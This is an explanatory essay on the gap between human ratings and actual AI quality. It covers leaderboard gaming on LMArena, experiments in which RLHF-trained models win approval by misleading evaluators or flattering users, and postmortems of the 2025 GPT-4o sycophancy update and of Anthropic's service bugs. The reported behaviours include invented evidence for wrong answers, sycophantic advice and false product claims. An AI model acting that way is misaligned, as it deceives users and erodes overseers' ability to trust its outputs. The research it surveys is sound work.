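Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard then called LMArena. The rated model was an experimental chat version, listed on the site as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and differed from the version people could download.

Meta told The Verge that it had optimised the experimental version for chat and that this version also did well on LMArena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 8 April, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to test the downloadable version and said they would tighten their rules.

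The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place and was 260th by November 2026, mostly because hundreds of newer models had joined. Comparing both versions with models that haven't changed is fairer. In ratings that Arena calculated from July 2025 data, the experimental version ranked between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were 158th and 161st in November 2026. The experimental version would therefore probably have been about 100 places above the downloadable one. Style may account for some of the gap, since the July ratings didn't adjust for it and the November ones apparently do.

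People who saw the experimental version's answers without its name did prefer them, and the ranking reflected that correctly. But anyone who picked Maverick because of its rank got a model that wrote differently. If the tuning was as easy as Meta has said, a developer can win many votes without matching its rivals in other respects.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current rules, requires a company that wants a rating before its model is public to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if the released version turns out to differ from the tested one. An earlier version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, let companies testing public models choose a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that can change a model's tone. The current rules no longer mention this option.

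### Testing many versions in private

Three weeks after the Maverick affair, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard had deeper problems. The paper examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so both sides had an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

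The central complaint was that companies could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the results and publish only the result they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but saw none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of several ratings raises the expected score even if the model doesn't improve. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, each of which did well on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

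Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points. A summary box in their paper still gives the figure that Arena criticized, about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

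The two estimates differ partly because the simulated versions varied in real strength as well as luck, whereas Arena counted only luck. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 from 50 tests implies about 5.

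Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but if one of 27 versions really appeals more to voters, it will keep its higher rating. Arena considers this a benefit because the site has helped a company find its best model. That is fair if the best model is the one that appeals most to voters. Otherwise, testing many versions is an efficient way to select for charm, and the rating becomes a worse measure of quality, as Goodhart's law predicts.

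Even the smaller estimate matters when the top models' scores are so close. In November 2026, an extra 11 points would have tied the tenth-placed model with the third.

Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received far more data from the site. Google received about 19% of it and OpenAI about 20% through comparisons involving their models, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30%. The organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics, not 8.8%. The two figures differ mostly because they count different models as open. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones gives 38.6%.

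Data from the site could help a company train a model to win there. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model would win more human votes. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the site's, so training on Arena data probably gives a model an advantage on the site too, though the experiment didn't measure it.

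Willison (2025) reports in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already become suspicious of the leaderboard. Karpathy had tried a top-ranked Gemini model for a few days and found it worse than what he was used to, while Claude 3.5, a favourite of his, ranked low. He was one user who knew which model he was using, so his experience can't show that the ranking misrepresented voters' preferences, but it does show that the ranking was a poor guide to which models suited his own work.

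Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version, which helps correct ratings that were high by luck. It also now lists retired models publicly. But companies may still test as many versions as the site can handle and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every result.

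### What the votes measure

Arena can show which answers a large group of people prefer when they compare them side by side without seeing the models' names. Users write their own prompts and add new ones every day, so developers can't memorise the test. Few other methods capture reactions to tone on a similar scale, and hiding the names removes a bias that affects most reviews.

The voters are people who choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they aren't a sample of the public. In mid-2025 their prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. About a third counted as hard, and by Arena's stricter definition that November, only 5.5% were at expert level. Arena now inserts comparisons into ordinary chats, which has brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a 2026 rating reflects a somewhat different mix of work than a 2024 rating.

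Users cast about 70% of the votes in the 2025 data at the first opportunity in a conversation. Including later votes lowered the ratings of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini, so they may have been struggling to continue another model's work, something people who use a single chatbot rarely ask for.

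Voters can't reliably judge claims they don't check. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that people and LLM judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. More votes won't correct an error that most voters share. Votes also don't measure later outcomes, such as whether the advice worked or whether the user still likes the model's manner after a month. Early approval can mislead, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which did well with users in short tests.

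A high rank is also a poor guide to which model suits a particular person. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the site since February. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had joined in September. These rankings are weak evidence that nine months of development had made models no better for a difficult mathematics project.

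In June 2026 Arena also launched a ranking for models that carry out long tasks, which uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, complain or have to try again. This behaviour reflects quality better than a first impression does, but someone still has to decide how to score it. Until September, the score for responding to correction counted only whether a model fixed mistakes that users pointed out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit and one that made none earned nothing.

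## Controlled experiments in which answers seem better than they are

Arena's voters choose the answer that appeals to them more, and usually nobody finds out which answer was better. In a controlled experiment, researchers can measure actual quality separately and compare it with people's judgements. Simple arithmetic shows what to expect when people select answers by how good they seem.

### What happens when a developer keeps the best-rated answer

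Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the sum of the answer's quality and the appeal of its style:

rating = quality + style

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Quality and style each follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The variance, a measure of spread, is 1 for quality and 3 for style, so the answers differ more in style than in quality. If the two are independent, their variances add up to 4, and the standard deviation of the ratings is 2, the square root of 4.

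The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning rating is therefore about 3.5 points above average. The expected quality of the winner depends on covariance, which measures how far two things rise and fall together:

expected quality = rating × (covariance of quality and rating ÷ variance of rating)

When quality and style are independent, the covariance of quality and rating equals the variance of quality, which is 1. A quarter of the 3.5 points, or about 0.9, therefore comes from quality, and the rest comes from style. The developer still gains some quality, but about half as much as they would by choosing on quality alone.

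Now suppose that the better answers tend to be less appealing, with a covariance of −1.2 between quality and style.

| Step | Independent | Covariance of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of rating | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.6 |
| Standard deviation of rating | 2 | 1.26 |
| Rise in rating | 1.77 × 2 = 3.5 | 1.77 × 1.26 = 2.2 |
| Covariance of quality and rating | 1 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| Change in quality | 3.5 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.9 | 2.2 × (−0.2) ÷ 1.6 = −0.3 |

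The winning answer now seems better than average but is slightly worse, so the developer would have done better to pick at random. Choosing from more answers widens the gap between rating and quality. With 1,000 answers, the rating would rise by about 4.1 and quality would fall by about 0.5.

Quality falls in this example only if the covariance between quality and style is below −1, which here means a correlation below about −0.58. A weaker negative correlation only reduces the gain in quality. For quality to fall, style must also vary more than quality does. Training a model on a reward model's scores favours high-scoring answers much as picking one answer from 16 does, though the two methods differ. An experiment therefore needs to establish both whether style sways people and whether the appealing style goes with worse answers.

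### Mistakes in a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. The researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, and in other versions to use either technical or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and a separate group marked errors. As a check, the researchers themselves carefully marked errors in a sample of 300 answers.

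The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they missed many errors in every tone, and the most in confident answers. They earned 60p for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on each pair.

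The sample contained only about 60 answers for each set of instructions, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers, too few to show that confident answers contained more errors. The evidence that crowdworkers overlook more errors in confident answers is stronger. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, and that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

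Confident and technical language also hid repetition from the crowdworkers, even though spotting it doesn't require checking Wikipedia. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of confident answers and 15.2% of technical ones, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2% and 3.2%.

The crowdworkers' general opinion of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts, which would be another halo effect. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although changing the prompt could not have made its claims less true.

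Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68. Some of this correlation may be deserved, since answers that are more likely to be correct need less hedging. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a rival model whose answers received similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. A better test would compare the same model before and after that training.

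### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues made that comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that uses a reward model. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program that solved a problem.

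The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers about stories, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, didn't know which version of the model had written it, and earned more for being right. The researchers independently checked the answers about stories against those agreed on by readers with no time limit, and the programs with automatic tests, 34 per problem on average.

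Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, using Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, using people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
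| Programs, using two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests caught only the original's mistake. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

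Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

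Chandna and colleagues then corrected the one of the three set-ups that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model with room for the full story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement.

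The original team told Chandna and colleagues that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper hadn't mentioned it, and a model that can't see the story can do little but bluff. The software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task with corrections or repeat the tests with people.

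The original experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and that careful evaluators may not notice. It is weak evidence that training on human feedback usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

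Fabricated references are a simple example of how the incentive could work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that people can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced without checking the references, which is expensive and usually skipped in preference training. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment wasn't given the story, so it was like a rater who never looks up a reference.

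### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about an argument may not want to hear that they behaved badly, so good advice and appealing advice can conflict more here than in most tasks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a preference for agreement in the training data can bias a reward model and so change the behaviour of the model trained with it.

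In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such advice affects people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

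Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to take the user's side or to challenge them. An October 2025 preprint had already reported the third experiment and one of the first two.

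The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic advice, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
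| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, which people know far more about than a short reply can tell them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after critical advice and 50% after sycophantic advice. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating.

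Unlike taking the user's side, a warm, human-sounding tone had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. People trusted advice labelled as AI-written less than advice labelled as human-written, but it changed their judgement about as much. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more.

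For the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community's verdict served as the independent check. By that standard, sycophantic advice misled participants about their own conduct, and they rated it more highly. But a Reddit verdict is itself a collection of opinions. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared the models with crowdworkers' judgements, though people in another culture might judge the same conflicts differently.

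The experiment with real conflicts had no such check. Nobody heard from the other person, so we can't tell which participants owed an apology. Some may have been right, and the critical model may have led them to apologise needlessly. The experiment shows that agreement changes people's intentions and raises ratings, but not how many people the agreement misled.

The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, not with neutral advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. Either way, a developer deciding what to reward faces the same problem, because the model that challenges people gets lower ratings.

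### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also misjudge the overall benefit of using an AI model, even when they can test each answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied 16 programmers working on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers had worked on their project for an average of five years.

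The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each on average. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the effect as follows:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

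The researchers also adjusted for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

The recorded task times also contradicted outside experts. Economists had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%. The programmers recorded the times themselves, so their own data contradicted their overall impression. A programmer has no direct way to notice the difference, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI makes the difference measurable.

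The study can't show why the programmers were wrong. In Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush said that the work doesn't fully address that question and covers only time, which is one aspect of productivity. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the claim that AI slows programmers down, which it suspected might not be true in general. According to the paper, the slowdown depended partly on the setting, in which experts worked on code they already knew well.

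METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Period | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 programmers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

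Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, although neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

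*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found larger benefits for some tasks and programmers than for others. To see how much the missing tasks might matter, it also used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which is a plausible high figure rather than a best guess.

Time has also become harder to measure. Some programmers now start an AI agent on one task and do something else while they wait, so it isn't clear how many minutes to count. METR's options for future studies include shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and randomly assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing. Fixed tasks would stop people from leaving out the tasks where AI helps most, but they would be less like the programmers' own work. Assigning each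 person to one condition would make it even harder to recruit anyone who dislikes working without AI.

METR has also continued to ask people for their own estimates. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was three times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

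The 2025 slowdown doesn't apply to the tools programmers use now. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

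The difference between 12 and 1.9 doesn't prove that the employees were exaggerating. A company's progress also depends on things such as computing power, so staff working 12 times as fast wouldn't necessarily make its models improve 12 times as fast. But the employees' figure came from informal polls and interviews. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them even when it does help, and the 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat such estimates as measurements.

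### Whether people would stand by their ratings

One objection to these experiments is that they treat pleasantness as a mistake, when enjoying a confident answer or feeling better after a supportive conversation is a real benefit. The objection is right in some cases, such as a poem that moves its reader. A useful way to identify these cases is to ask whether people would give the same rating after learning the relevant facts.

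Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *RLHS*. They had 200 people shop in an imaginary online store. Each had to find out from a chatbot which of three products met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

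Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. The others used one trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the ratings in both cases, but the participants were real people.

| Training | First rating, out of 5 | Rating after the facts | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
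| On ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. An independent check against the store's list of product features showed that the first chatbot had led many people to buy products that didn't meet their requirement. In simulated conversations, a model trained on immediate ratings had claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. People liked talking to the first chatbot but didn't stand by their ratings later, so most of its appeal can't count as a benefit. The second chatbot was almost as pleasant and didn't disappoint people afterwards, which suggests that a developer can sometimes please people and also serve them well.

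The test was easy because the researchers chose each person's requirement and nobody spent their own money. The relevant facts can also be harder to identify than a screen's resolution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used a similar marketplace and found that true but misleading statements harmed people's decisions more after training on human feedback. Someone who checked each statement would find nothing false, so they would need to be told what the chatbot had left out before they could give a fair second rating.

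Hosking and colleagues didn't go back to their raters, but probably few people would stand by a high rating for a news summary after learning that it misreported the news. A reader who only wanted a lively product description might stand by their rating despite factual errors. The programmers in METR's first trial are a more mixed case. One of them hesitated to join the second trial because "I really like using AI!", and other programmers didn't want to work without it even for $50 an hour. Someone who learns that AI made them slower may sensibly still prefer it because the work is less tiring. Less tiring work wouldn't help someone who was using AI to meet a deadline, and both people would still have been wrong about how much time it saved.

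Sycophantic advice is the hardest case because it affects people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues could have shown participants the other person's account of the conflict and asked them to rate the advice again. Some would probably have lowered their ratings, but others might still have valued the support, and the ratings would still have excluded the person waiting for an apology.

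## Reports from deployed systems when impressions and metrics disagreed

Researchers running an experiment can decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has only test scores, ratings and complaints, which sometimes conflict. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained cases in which they trusted good scores and later accepted that the people with doubts had been right.

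### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to it that combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used to train the model.

OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can also favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

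An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.9 on clicks. Training on the main reward alone favours the frank answer. If clicks make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.73, and the flattering one scores 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer even though it scores lower on the main reward.

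Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' subjective doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

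Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI was more worried that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

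The A/B test recorded human judgement too, so the disagreement was between users, whose impressions favoured the update, and some experts, whose impressions counted against it. One likely reason is that a user whose own idea is praised may think the praise is deserved, while a tester who holds many conversations notices that the model praises everything. People who compared screenshots after the launch could notice the same thing. The result also fits the experiments in which people rated sycophantic advice more highly than critical advice.

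Willison (2025) took OpenAI's account as more evidence that "the entire AI industry runs on 'vibes'", although OpenAI had overruled its own vibe check in this case.

OpenAI is the main source on its own mistake, but journalists have checked parts of its account. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had mentioned that it looked at patterns of use, but not that users returned to this version more often.

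The investigation also contradicts OpenAI's account of what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some of the experts had already identified the problem, and the company had more than a vague impression to act on.

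OpenAI said that the rollback returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was also sycophantic. They reported that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, which supports their account. Scores therefore seem to have influenced the rollback as well as the original mistake.

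OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes. It also said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with personality or other behaviour, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. That gives testers' impressions more weight, but it is hard to tell how much they deserve, because OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt that a model was off and turned out to be wrong.

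### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, especially at programming. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, and its evaluations didn't show the problem. It began an investigation in late August, after the complaints persisted and became more frequent, and found three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs.

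| Bug | Started | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Faulty settings on some chips | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler error | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out |

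The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic did not publish comparable shares for the other two bugs.

A small share of requests went to the wrong kind of server, but this affected many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service, the problem affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude.

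This pattern helps explain why users could notice a fault that an average score would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. A user whose requests were all misrouted would experience the full drop, but the overall success rate would fall by only 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 3.2 points if 16% were. A 500-question benchmark on which a model scores 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so it could easily miss both changes.

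Anthropic gives other reasons too. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid the damage in tests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

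Users were much less reliable at identifying the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting performance, while others thought it had switched to a cheaper, compressed version of the model. Sceptics blamed the users, saying their conversations or code might have grown too long for the model to handle. Anthropic said that all the reported problems came from bugs and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

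Outsiders can't fully check that denial, and a company would rather admit to a bug than to secret cost-cutting. The postmortem is still fairly credible because it gives dates and technical details that embarrass Anthropic, and because users could see some of the symptoms themselves. It shows, for example, that a workaround had been hiding the compiler error until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

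### Three product changes to Claude Code

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. Six months later, users again said that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic again could not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of March and April 2026 to three product changes. The models hadn't changed, and developers who connected to them directly were unaffected.

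On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which Anthropic considered a good tradeoff. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

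The evaluations did detect the effect of this change. Anthropic and its users disagreed about whether the loss was worth the shorter wait, which no benchmark can settle. Anthropic knowingly chose a default that made the product slightly less capable, so a user who guessed in March that it had lowered a setting would have been right. Its statement in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense.

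The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude normally has access to its earlier reasoning, including the reasons for each edit. To save money and time for people returning to an old session, Anthropic meant to delete that reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users said Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and used its tools oddly. In this case, they described the fault quite accurately without knowing its cause.

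The bug had got past several reviews by people and software, as well as automated tests and trials by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

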